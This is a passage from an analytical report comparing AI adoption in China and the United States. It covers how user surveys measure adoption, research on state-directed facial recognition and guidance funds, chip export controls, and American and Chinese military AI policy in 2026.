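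Timing explains a little of the gap. Microsoft's 15.4% averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, and CNNIC's count doubled in the six months to June. When Misra and colleagues used a three-month average, China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's launch. The 195 million figure comes from that 20% share, and it is still 320 million below CNNIC's count.

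Most of the rest probably comes from how Microsoft counts users. It can see which AI sites people visit on Windows computers if they share their data, but it cannot see most phones, so it estimates total use from the computer data. Suppose 20% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and half the population has a computer. Microsoft would then count 10% of the population as using AI on computers. If the country's web traffic is split evenly between phones and computers, Microsoft assumes that another 10% use AI on phones. It then subtracts 1 percentage point for people who do both (10% of 10%) to get 19%.

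This works only if people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their browsing. In China they don't seem to. QuestMobile's 546 million app users in September 2026 compare with just 26 million users of AI programs on personal computers. (People can also use AI through a browser, so the real imbalance is smaller.)

Microsoft also looks for only 19 AI tools. The list includes DeepSeek and the main chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba, but not ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular AI app in China, with 419 million monthly users in September 2026. Microsoft would stop counting someone who switched from DeepSeek to Doubao. This may partly explain why its figure for China has barely changed since 2025, while QuestMobile's grew by 82% in a year.

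The Chinese data are also limited. Misra and colleagues warn that they have little data for Russia, Iran and part of China. Where unusually few people share their data, they blend the country's figure with the world average. They don't give the sharing rate for China, but its figure of 15.4% was close to the world's 15.1% and may partly reflect this blending.

Finally, Microsoft and CNNIC define a user differently. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft counts anyone who visits one of the 19 tools even once, as long as they were active on the computer for at least 90 minutes that month. CNNIC surveys people, so its figure depends on what they remember and what they consider generative AI. It can also include schoolchildren and pensioners, whom Microsoft leaves out.

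CNNIC's count is the better guide to China, though it may be too high. The two app trackers gather their data separately, and both find more than half a billion users. Microsoft's figure for early 2026 amounts to about 160 million people, well under half of Doubao's audience alone.

### Who uses it more, Americans or Chinese?

Surveys of American households also give much higher figures than Microsoft does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, compared with Microsoft's figure of 28.3% for the second half of that year. Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. The Pew Research Center found in early 2024 that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, but it asked only about that product.

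Surveys suggest that Americans and Chinese people use AI at similar rates. More than half of working-age Americans used generative AI in the summer of 2025, and about half of all Chinese people did a year later. The Chinese share would be higher if it excluded the very young and the old, but the American share has probably also risen since, so these figures cannot settle which country is ahead. Microsoft's ranking is weak evidence that Americans use AI twice as much as Chinese people, because its estimate for the United States is rough and its estimate for China is worse.

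AI use also varies widely within a country, which national averages don't show. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that 32.9% of working-age people in American metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 16.2% in rural counties. Microsoft used the same kind of data for both types of county, so this gap is more believable than the one it finds between the United States and China.

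### Firms, factories and public services

Firms' use of AI matters more to the economy than individuals' use, but the figures for firms are even harder to compare. According to CNNIC's 2026 report, more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more workers used AI in 2025. These figures don't show that Chinese industry is ahead, because Eurostat's covers shops and hotels as well as factories and includes many firms too small to be counted in the Chinese figure. Both figures include firms that use AI for only one minor task.

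AI use can also differ widely between a country's firms and its people. Denmark had the highest share of firms using AI in the EU in 2025, at 42%, but Microsoft ranked its population 20th in the world for AI use in the second half of that year, far behind France's.

Public services have the weakest figures of all. The count of 72 Chinese local governments with DeepSeek, for example, covers installations and not use.

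### Trust in AI

People in China are far more likely than Americans to say they trust AI. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations company, 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. For a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

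This could be an advantage for China, since a government or company can introduce AI faster if people don't resist it. But some people in authoritarian states may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey. Trust is also a poor predictor of use. People in emerging economies trust AI more, but Microsoft estimates that only 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used it in early 2026, compared with 27.5% in the Global North. Microsoft attributes the difference to electricity, internet access and digital skills, and people need all three before their opinion of AI has much effect on whether they use it.

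### What China's targets count

The AI Plus plan, which China's State Council published in August 2025, calls for the "penetration" of applications such as "new-generation intelligent terminals" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals are devices such as phones, computers, cars and household appliances, and agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Foreign commentators often quote these targets, but the plan does not specify what the percentages are a share of, so the 2030 target does not necessarily mean that 90% of people or firms will be using AI.

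China's progress toward its 2027 target depends heavily on which definition is used. QuestMobile counts 546 million users of dedicated AI apps, about 39% of China's population, which is a little over halfway to the target. But it also counts 783 million users of the AI that phone makers build into their devices, including features that offer suggestions unprompted, and it puts the total for general AI assistants at 1.16 billion, or 82% of the population. By that broader measure, China passed the target more than a year early, and much of the remaining growth will happen automatically as people replace old phones.

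Analysts of Chinese policy therefore tend to read the numbers as signals to officials rather than as forecasts. A mayor or ministry learns from them that Beijing wants AI in use quickly and everywhere, and will reward whoever can report progress. 郑 describes the same shift in CNNIC's report, from mastering the technology to using and governing it. The drawback, which Zhang and Mora also found in Alpha's transport system, is that officials under strong pressure can easily meet a vague target on paper. Here, they can choose the definition that suits them.

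### Do authoritarian states use AI more?

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore top Microsoft's list, and neither is a liberal democracy. The Emirates is a federation of monarchies, and one party has governed Singapore since independence, though the country holds elections. Ireland, France and Norway, all democracies, come next, and Qatar, a monarchy like the Emirates, is tenth.

Income explains much more of the ranking than regime type does. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's AI use and its income per head, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. A fairer comparison therefore sets countries of similar income side by side. These are their figures for the first half of 2025:

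| Income per head | Authoritarian or semi-authoritarian | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| $68,000 to $88,000 | Singapore 58.6%, Qatar 35.7% | Norway 45.3%, Denmark 26.6% |
| $31,000 to $34,000 | Saudi Arabia 23.7%, Kuwait 17.7% | Czechia 26.0%, Japan 16.7% |
| $12,000 to $15,000 | China 15.4%, Kazakhstan 12.7%, Russia 7.6% | Argentina 17.8%, Mexico 16.7% |
| $3,400 to $4,500 | Jordan 25.4%, Egypt 12.5% | Philippines 17.1%, Bolivia 10.9% |

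The ranges overlap in three of the four rows. The democracies lead only in the third row, where the data for China and Russia are particularly poor. A sample of seventeen countries is too small to rule out a small effect of regime type, but a large one should be visible.

The best evidence for an authoritarian advantage is that the Emirates and Singapore both have far more AI users than their income predicts. But both are small, urban and unusually well administered, and most people in the Emirates are foreigners who moved there to work, so neither is much of a guide to what will happen in China, a country of 1.4 billion people.

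Regime type doesn't seem to explain changes in AI use over time either. South Korea, a democracy, had the largest gain in Microsoft's table in early 2026, at 6.4 percentage points, just ahead of the Emirates. Microsoft links the earlier part of South Korea's rise to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than previous models. China's jump in early 2025 also followed the release of a good, cheap product in the local language.

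### Why counting users says little about productivity

Nearly all these figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they use it or what they gain from it. The average user of a Chinese AI app spent 173.5 minutes on it in September 2026, or less than six minutes a day. In CNNIC's survey, 76% of users said they asked AI questions, while only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

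Workers in Singapore have adopted AI faster than their employers. The country is second in the world in Microsoft's ranking of individual AI use, but only 24% of AI users there think their company's leaders clearly agree on an AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26%, according to a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). If Ding is right that a general-purpose technology brings gains only after firms reorganise around it, high individual use may not be enough to produce them.

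A low ranking can also hide intensive use. Japan ranked 48th in early 2026, but its software developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub, a site for sharing code, than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. This is also a measure of activity, since more code isn't necessarily better software. A car factory that uses AI to find faulty welds might save millions but add almost nobody to the national count of users, far fewer than a thousand pupils who ask a chatbot to do their homework.

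## Does state direction produce better AI than the market does?

User counts also can't show whether state direction produces better AI than the market does. Under state direction, the government sets goals and steers money, data, purchases or chips towards them, while in a market, private firms and investors choose what to build, mainly for profit. The best evidence on state direction comes from the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who have studied China's facial recognition companies with several co-authors.

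### What police video did for commercial software

A company that runs facial recognition for a Chinese police force can train its software on the force's video. It may then be able to reuse the data or the trained algorithm in a product for shops. But the contract also keeps its engineers busy with police work, so the company could make fewer commercial products. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured which effect was stronger.

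Researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted new products using an official register in which firms must record new software and major upgrades. They couldn't see how much video each contract provided, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that local authorities had already bought, and called a contract data-rich if the area had more cameras per person than the median.

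Any police contract can bring a company money, prestige and political connections as well as data, and the companies that win contracts may be better to begin with. The study therefore compares police contractors with one another, before and after each company's first contract. Over the next three years, companies with data-poor contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products than the model would otherwise predict, and companies with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated benefit of the extra data, equal to 20% of what the companies had produced before their contracts. For government software, the estimated benefit was 2.9 products, or 52%.

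The result is fairly solid. The gap opened only after the contracts began, and it remained when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai or adjusted for the contract's value and the area's wealth. But the number of registered products is weak evidence of their quality, and the program that sorted them into commercial and government software was right only about 72% of the time.

Every company in this comparison worked for the state. The study therefore shows that a contract with more data helps a company more than one with less, not that state direction beats a market. A democracy could share its data in the same way. Beraja and colleagues mention Amazon's contract with Britain's National Health Service, which holds medical data that isn't publicly available. They also warn that giving data to chosen firms could discourage new ones from entering the industry.

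### Protests, police purchases and exports

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition to control protest, and whether it works. The study compares 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, taken from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020, with police purchases in each prefecture (an administrative area below the province). When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

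Restless areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as faster economic growth. So the economists repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather at times of unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but shouldn't otherwise affect what software the police buy. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

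It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The study therefore measures how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. The rise was about a quarter smaller in prefectures where the police had one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had both more AI and more cameras. AI purchases by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no such difference, so the explanation is probably surveillance rather than a richer or more competent local government. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, and the data on unrest come from news reports, although China censors news.

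The companies also gained. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest registered about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. This effect is much larger than 1.9 products because it covers all kinds of software and measures the benefit of having any contract. Firms without contracts didn't seem to lose out. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. But they describe most of the new products as small inventions, and they don't claim that China's success in AI comes mainly from repression.

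In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44% of China's deals and 24% of America's, according to an earlier version of the paper (2023).

China might sell more of everything to autocracies and weak democracies, so the study compares its surveillance AI exports with its other high-technology exports. Relative to those other exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was roughly zero. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest.

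Elections tended to become less fair in the countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. In a Taipei Times commentary, the economists treated both the purchases and the unfair elections as results of a government's attempt to tighten its control, rather than blaming the technology. The export figures suggest that a state's domestic demand can help create an export industry. Chinese development loans and export subsidies may also have helped, and the study can't fully separate out their effects.

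### Why language models are different

Facial recognition suits state direction unusually well because the state is a major customer and owns video that companies can't get elsewhere. That video is of little use for training language models. Their developers also sell mainly to businesses and the public, so a police contract would bring in only a small part of the income they need.

They also need huge amounts of compute, which a city police department can't provide. The number of registered products is a reasonable measure for an industry that makes many small applications, but it would be almost useless for measuring the competition to build a few very capable models. All the data on contracts and exports end by 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

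The findings could still apply where governments hold data that companies lack. Beraja and colleagues suggest health records and satellite images as examples. Robotics may be the closest parallel today, because there is no web-sized collection of data that could teach a robot to fold a shirt or fit a car door. Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, according to Chan. If that data proves useful, state direction may help with robots even though it hasn't with chatbots.

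### Officials as investors

Governments can also steer AI by investing in companies. China's main tool is the guidance fund, a public investment fund that operates partly like a private venture capital firm. A government agency usually runs the fund and can veto its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. The fund is meant to make a profit but also to serve political goals, and many funds must invest in their own city or province.

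Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, partly because local officials were competing with one another. Since 2019 they have created about 115 a year, as the economy slowed and the rules became stricter. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 funds, which had $912 billion in capital by mid-2023. Most of the money passed through other funds first, so they followed it through up to four layers of ownership. They found that $184 billion had gone to 9,623 AI firms since 2000. They identified AI firms by keywords that include "big data" and "automation", so most of these firms probably have nothing to do with frontier models.

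AI made up a similar share of government and private funds' investments, at 23% and 21% respectively. But private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread across the country and were most over-represented in poor provinces. This wider spread may correct a market failure, because China's restrictions on moving between regions make it hard for founders in poor provinces to go where the private investors are.

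Government funds also chose companies that looked weaker. At the time of investment, privately backed AI firms had produced about three times as much software as state-backed ones. The state-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023. That doesn't fit the idea that officials simply waste money or give it to their friends. But high percentage growth is easier to achieve from a small base. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while a firm that goes from three to fifteen grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed firms still had more software in total at the end of that period.

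About 4,100 AI firms received both government and private investment, and in 71% of cases the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when state money had reached it through another fund. Perhaps local officials know about good companies that private investors have missed. But investors may also like companies with political protection, whatever the quality of their software. The study can't rule that out because the money wasn't assigned at random, and Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to show whether the results justified the cost.

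### Money, electricity and data centres

Building the most capable AI models takes far more money than building a typical start-up. Four big American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about three and a half times what China's government funds put into AI firms in more than two decades. China's new national venture capital fund is worth $138 billion, about a fifth of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, and it has to cover other technologies too. The American and Chinese figures cover different kinds of spending, and the Chinese figures leave out subsidies and cheap loans from state banks, but the gap is far too large for those omissions to explain easily.

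Chinese companies can't close the funding gap with their American rivals on their own. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, less than the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Chan notes that Chinese start-ups have much less access to capital and worse chips than their American rivals. So far, profit-seeking investors have paid for more AI capacity than the Chinese state has.

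China does better with electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which produces well below its maximum most of the time. State-owned companies run China's grid and can build long power lines without years of negotiation with landowners and local authorities. In the United States, a company with the money and chips for a data centre may have to wait years for a grid connection.

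Cheap electricity partly makes up for weak chips. Huawei connects hundreds of its chips into large systems that perform well but use more power for the same work than American systems do. A country with plenty of electricity can supply that power more easily.

The Chinese state also influences where companies build data centres and who can afford to use them. In 2022 Beijing began its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which directs data centres to hubs, several of them in inland provinces with cheap land and power. Some cities issue computing vouchers, which refund part of what a company pays to rent chips. The vouchers help small firms that could not otherwise afford to train or run a model. They also help local officials find customers for data centres they encouraged companies to build.

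### Waste and idle capacity

That second use became important because some of the new data centres had few customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported estimates from the Chinese press that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Many of the investors had no experience of AI. They had built data centres for companies that wanted to train models, often in places too remote to give users quick answers.

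Yet Moonshot ran out of computing capacity in July 2026. An idle data centre is little use to a frontier lab if its chips are old, or if it has only a few hundred when the lab needs tens of thousands in one place. Demand had also grown a lot by then. The local targets may have produced too many small data centres while the country had too little of the compute its best labs needed.

Some more expensive failures have been in the chip industry. Hongxin, a chipmaker in Wuhan, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan with local government support, but collapsed in 2020 and 2021 without producing chips commercially. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* describes widespread corruption and waste in the state-backed chip funds that came before the national AI fund. But it argues that China has since changed its approach, and that the old failures are a poor guide to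 the new system.

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu of Stanford University doubt that any such change would be enough. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), they argue that the Communist Party's control of courts, banks and markets allows isolated successes but not the long series of inventions that an industrial revolution needs. They say that China is caught in a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices because households have too little income to buy what the factories make, while the state keeps funding more production.

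Critics of state direction make their best argument when they point to soft budget constraints. A company has a soft budget constraint if it expects the government to rescue it when it loses money, which gives it little reason to stop a bad project. If thirty cities each want an AI industry, and each has a fund that must invest locally, they may build thirty versions of the same thing and keep all of them going. Private investors also overbuild. American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, until many of them went bankrupt. A local government can keep funding a failing project for much longer.

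Other parts of the case are less convincing. Guo and Xu argue that high American wages create strong demand for automation and that China's weak economy does not, but China has more than five times as many industrial robots as the United States. They compare DeepSeek to Sputnik, as the star product of a state that can mobilise huge resources, although a private hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work. They give China's leading models 10 to 150 million monthly users each, but leave out Doubao, which has far more. They also claim that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. Imperial Germany led the world in chemicals but was not a democracy, and few people in Britain could vote when its factories first adopted steam.

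They also give no figures for overcapacity in AI itself. Overproduction is bad for the investors who pay for it, but it can help users. Chinese developers have repeatedly cut prices to win customers, and many give their models away. This makes it harder for them to pay for the next model, as Guo and Xu warn, but it also makes AI cheaper for China's factories and hospitals, which the government says it wants.

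### How export controls confuse the comparison

China's system is harder to judge because the United States is trying to hold it back. American export controls cover the best AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories must use older ones and print a single chip layer in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error, so fewer chips work.

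Chan thinks the export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. In April 2026, he reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year and that Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000. China's main chip factories hoped to make five times as many advanced chips within one or two years. Chinese companies have begun testing an older type of lithography machine made in China, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it is probably years from commercial use.

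These are mostly plans, and chip counts can mislead because each Chinese chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Chan doesn't expect individual Chinese chips to catch up in the foreseeable future. But the controls have changed how Chinese companies behave. AI labs now work closely with Huawei and Cambricon to make their models run well on Chinese chips, which they had little reason to do when they could buy Nvidia's. Huawei has also made its new chips more compatible with Nvidia's software, which makes switching easier for developers.

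China's government set out to build a leading chip industry years before these controls, but Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market for AI chips. The state could fund factories, but customers still preferred Nvidia's better chips. After Washington restricted sales of those chips, Chinese chipmakers won a much larger share of the market, though still less than half in 2025. American policy therefore accounts for part of the apparent success of Chinese industrial policy.

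The export controls also make China's failures hard to interpret. Chinese labs trail American ones, but they have had to work with far less compute. If they had been able to buy any chips they liked, they might have caught up, which would count in favour of the Chinese system. Or they might have relied on American suppliers and made fewer of the efficiency improvements they are now known for. Nobody has a good way to estimate which is more likely.

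### Two mixed systems

China's best-known AI developers are mostly private. Investors and technology companies financed Moonshot. Alibaba and ByteDance grew large by selling online services. Z.ai has raised money from both private investors and several city governments' funds. These companies depend on the state's goodwill and must follow its censorship rules, but they choose their own research and compete hard with one another. The record of Chinese language models therefore reflects market competition as well as state direction.

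The United States government also shapes its AI market. It decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, buys AI for its agencies and armed forces, and pays for much of the university research that companies draw on. Beraja and colleagues compare China's police contracts with the American military research that led to the internet. Congress voted tens of billions of dollars for chip factories in 2022, and in 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Federal and local officials also decide how quickly a company can get permission for a power station or a data centre.

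The US government may become even more involved in the AI industry. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that President Trump has discussed "partnerships" with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that would give the government a share of their profits. In 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer caused a controversy by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. With a backstop, investors would expect the government to cover some of the losses if the company could not pay, so American AI would also have a soft budget constraint.

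### Which tasks suit state direction

Since both systems are mixed, it makes more sense to ask which tasks benefit from a larger state role than to pick a winner.

There is little evidence that state direction is better at invention. The Chinese state's police contracts led to many new products but apparently few major advances. Guo and Xu note that major international AI awards have rarely, if ever, gone to researchers for breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. But awards often come many years after the work, so they are weak evidence about the labs of 2026. Chan reports that as many as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese, though many Chinese researchers work in the United States. China clearly has the talent, and its strongest recent models came from companies that were largely free to choose what to work on.

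State direction and the market have different strengths in building ever larger AI systems. American companies have most of the world's compute because they can raise enormous sums from investors who expect enormous profits, but that spending could fall quickly if investors lost confidence. The Chinese state is better at providing electricity, and it can keep funding chip factories through years of losses. Its advantage in electricity may matter more if power becomes harder to obtain than chips, but at present China is limited more by chips.

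There is little evidence on whether state direction helps AI spread through the economy. Guidance funds reach poor provinces that private investors neglect, and Ding's theory suggests that this is where China most needs help. But the study of those funds counted the software that companies produced, so it doesn't show whether farms, clinics and small factories used any of it. Vouchers and free models make AI cheaper to try, but they help less if a firm has nobody who knows how to reorganise its work.

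State direction has had its clearest success in surveillance, where the government knows what it wants, pays for it and supplies the data. Chinese police got systems that probably reduce protest, and the companies that built them gained products and foreign customers. A democratic government could copy parts of this method for medicine or mapping, with strict rules on privacy and on which companies get the data. A state-run effort to build a frontier model is unlikely to work as well, because the main source of data and most of the customers are outside the government.

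## Do authoritarian armed forces adopt AI faster?

Democracies' armed forces are state-run too. Generals everywhere can order a unit to use a new system, and the government sets the goals, pays for the system and owns the data. So if authoritarian states adopt AI faster mainly because they can give orders, that advantage should shrink in the military. Two other differences might still matter: how willing rulers are to hand military tasks to machines, and how well their officers can reorganise around those machines.

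### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in his adoption-capacity theory that whether an armed force adopts a new way of fighting depends on what it costs and how much the force must change to use it. Costs are lower when civilian companies develop the same technology for their own customers. Change is hardest when it alters what a force regards as its main job, or lowers the standing of the people who run it. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits therefore favour powers that are already rich and strong, while cheap ones that require major change give others a chance to overtake them.

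*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier as an example. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and wanted the planes mainly to spot targets for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

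AI is expensive to train but cheap to copy, and most of it comes from civilian companies, so Horowitz thought it might spread quickly between armed forces. How much an armed force must reorganise to adopt it depends on the use. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, as the Pentagon's Project Maven does, saves analysts time without threatening anyone's career. Replacing a few crewed fighters with hundreds of cheap drones would threaten the pilots who run air forces. Horowitz blames resistance to this kind of change for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

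The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good way to measure an organisation's ability to change before it changes. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, object that Horowitz judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, and they suggest size instead. Neither measure would help much in comparing the Chinese and American armed forces, which are both huge and long established.

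### Would a distrustful ruler want obedient machines?

Horowitz thinks nearly every kind of government has a reason to want military AI. Elected leaders want fewer of their soldiers to die, while autocrats want to depend on fewer people because they do not trust them. Armed drones would make an autocrat less dependent on officers like Xu Qinxian, the commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, who in 1989 refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing.

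Distrust can also work against adoption. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how rulers who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty, keep units from talking to one another and make commanders ask permission before acting. An army run like that will struggle with AI, which depends on units sharing data and people near the fighting acting on the results. Replacing officers with drones doesn't remove the problem of loyalty either, because the ruler must then trust the programmers who control the drones' software. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a largely automatic system for launching its nuclear missiles if an attack killed the leadership, but left the last step to a few duty officers in a bunker.

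These two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of military AI on central control depends on what the AI does. Software that sends information to headquarters, or lets headquarters watch its own units, strengthens central control, while a weapon that picks its own targets after the enemy has jammed the radio weakens it. A distrustful ruler should therefore buy plenty of planning and monitoring software but be wary of weapons that operate without contact with headquarters.

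### What the Chinese military buys and says

China's official doctrine holds that war is becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be used in everything from logistics to command. Purchases are a better guide to how its armed forces are adopting AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI contracts from about 66,000 public procurement records for 2020. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The largest group of contracts was for autonomous vehicles, including drones, and only a few were for command systems.

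The public records can't settle which prediction is right. The purchases they list look like the opposite of what a ruler obsessed with control should buy, but the records leave out classified contracts, and command systems are among the things a military is most likely to keep secret. Many of the vehicles may also need constant human supervision.

Newer evidence shows Chinese military interest in language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had displayed a vehicle that used the company's model. This is evidence of what military units want to buy and what a manufacturer hopes to sell, but it doesn't show that soldiers use these systems or that the systems work.

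For about a decade, official Chinese military writing has complained of the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. These weaknesses give the military a strong reason to want software that helps commanders decide, but such commanders may also be bad at noticing when the software is wrong.

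Sam Bresnick of CSET surveyed Chinese articles on military AI in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable communications and whether they could test AI systems well enough to trust them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data. The writers may play up weaknesses to win funding, and they can't discuss secret projects, but their worries are hard to reconcile with the idea of an army rushing ahead without doubts.

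China's leaders clearly distrust their officers. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Outsiders cannot tell whether the purges have made the leadership keener on AI or have paralysed the officers who would buy it.

### The American strategy of January 2026

American policy is much easier to study. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a six-page AI strategy from Pete Hegseth. In it, he writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This claim appears between an instruction to "weaponize learning speed" and an order to measure how quickly projects deploy AI. Hegseth does not estimate either risk.

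He also applies the ranking to everything. The strategy sets up seven projects. One gives leading AI models to the department's three million staff, and another develops AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Accepting some errors for speed is sensible when a chatbot drafts a supply request, because someone can correct the draft, but it is much harder to justify in software that helps choose targets.

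Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate, along with slow hiring and contracting. The list also includes authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On a plain reading, that could include much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of War summarises the 2023 version as requiring that weapons perform reliably "under realistic conditions" and let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

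The strategy also directs officials to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release, so a six-week test would miss the deadline. Hegseth argues that troops shouldn't have to rely on models that are months or years old, and newer models are often more reliable. But a new model can also fail in new ways, so testers can't assume that the old model's results still hold.

Stanley (2026), whose office runs much of the programme, told a House committee in May that the programme had sped up the delivery of systems that supply commanders in the Middle East with battlefield data. He said the campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was proving the power of AI in war, and that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. Stanley has a stake in the programme's success, and fast delivery is not evidence of accuracy. Annett and Giordano (2026)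 report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon also planned to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, and that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believed the department had used too little AI in the past.

Reorganisation has taken longer, as Horowitz's theory predicts. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command only in the autumn, and two months later officials were still setting deadlines to settle the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command survives, it could give drone specialists a route to promotion that doesn't depend on pilots.

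### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. In it, President Trump wrote that earlier governments had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave no evidence for the claim about competitors.

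NSPM-11 is more careful about reliability than the January strategy. Trump told agencies to make sure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. He ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for a test range. But the methods were not due until early October, almost nine months after Hegseth ordered everyone to speed up.

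Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how he would protect American troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The civil liberties group EPIC called the promises to respect constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

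In China, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) appeared within three weeks of the memorandum and described it as an instruction to speed up military AI. Beijing can cite such a memorandum as a reason to hurry.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy most visibly affected contracts. Hegseth told officials to use models without company rules that might limit lawful military uses, and to add "any lawful use" language to every AI contract within 180 days.

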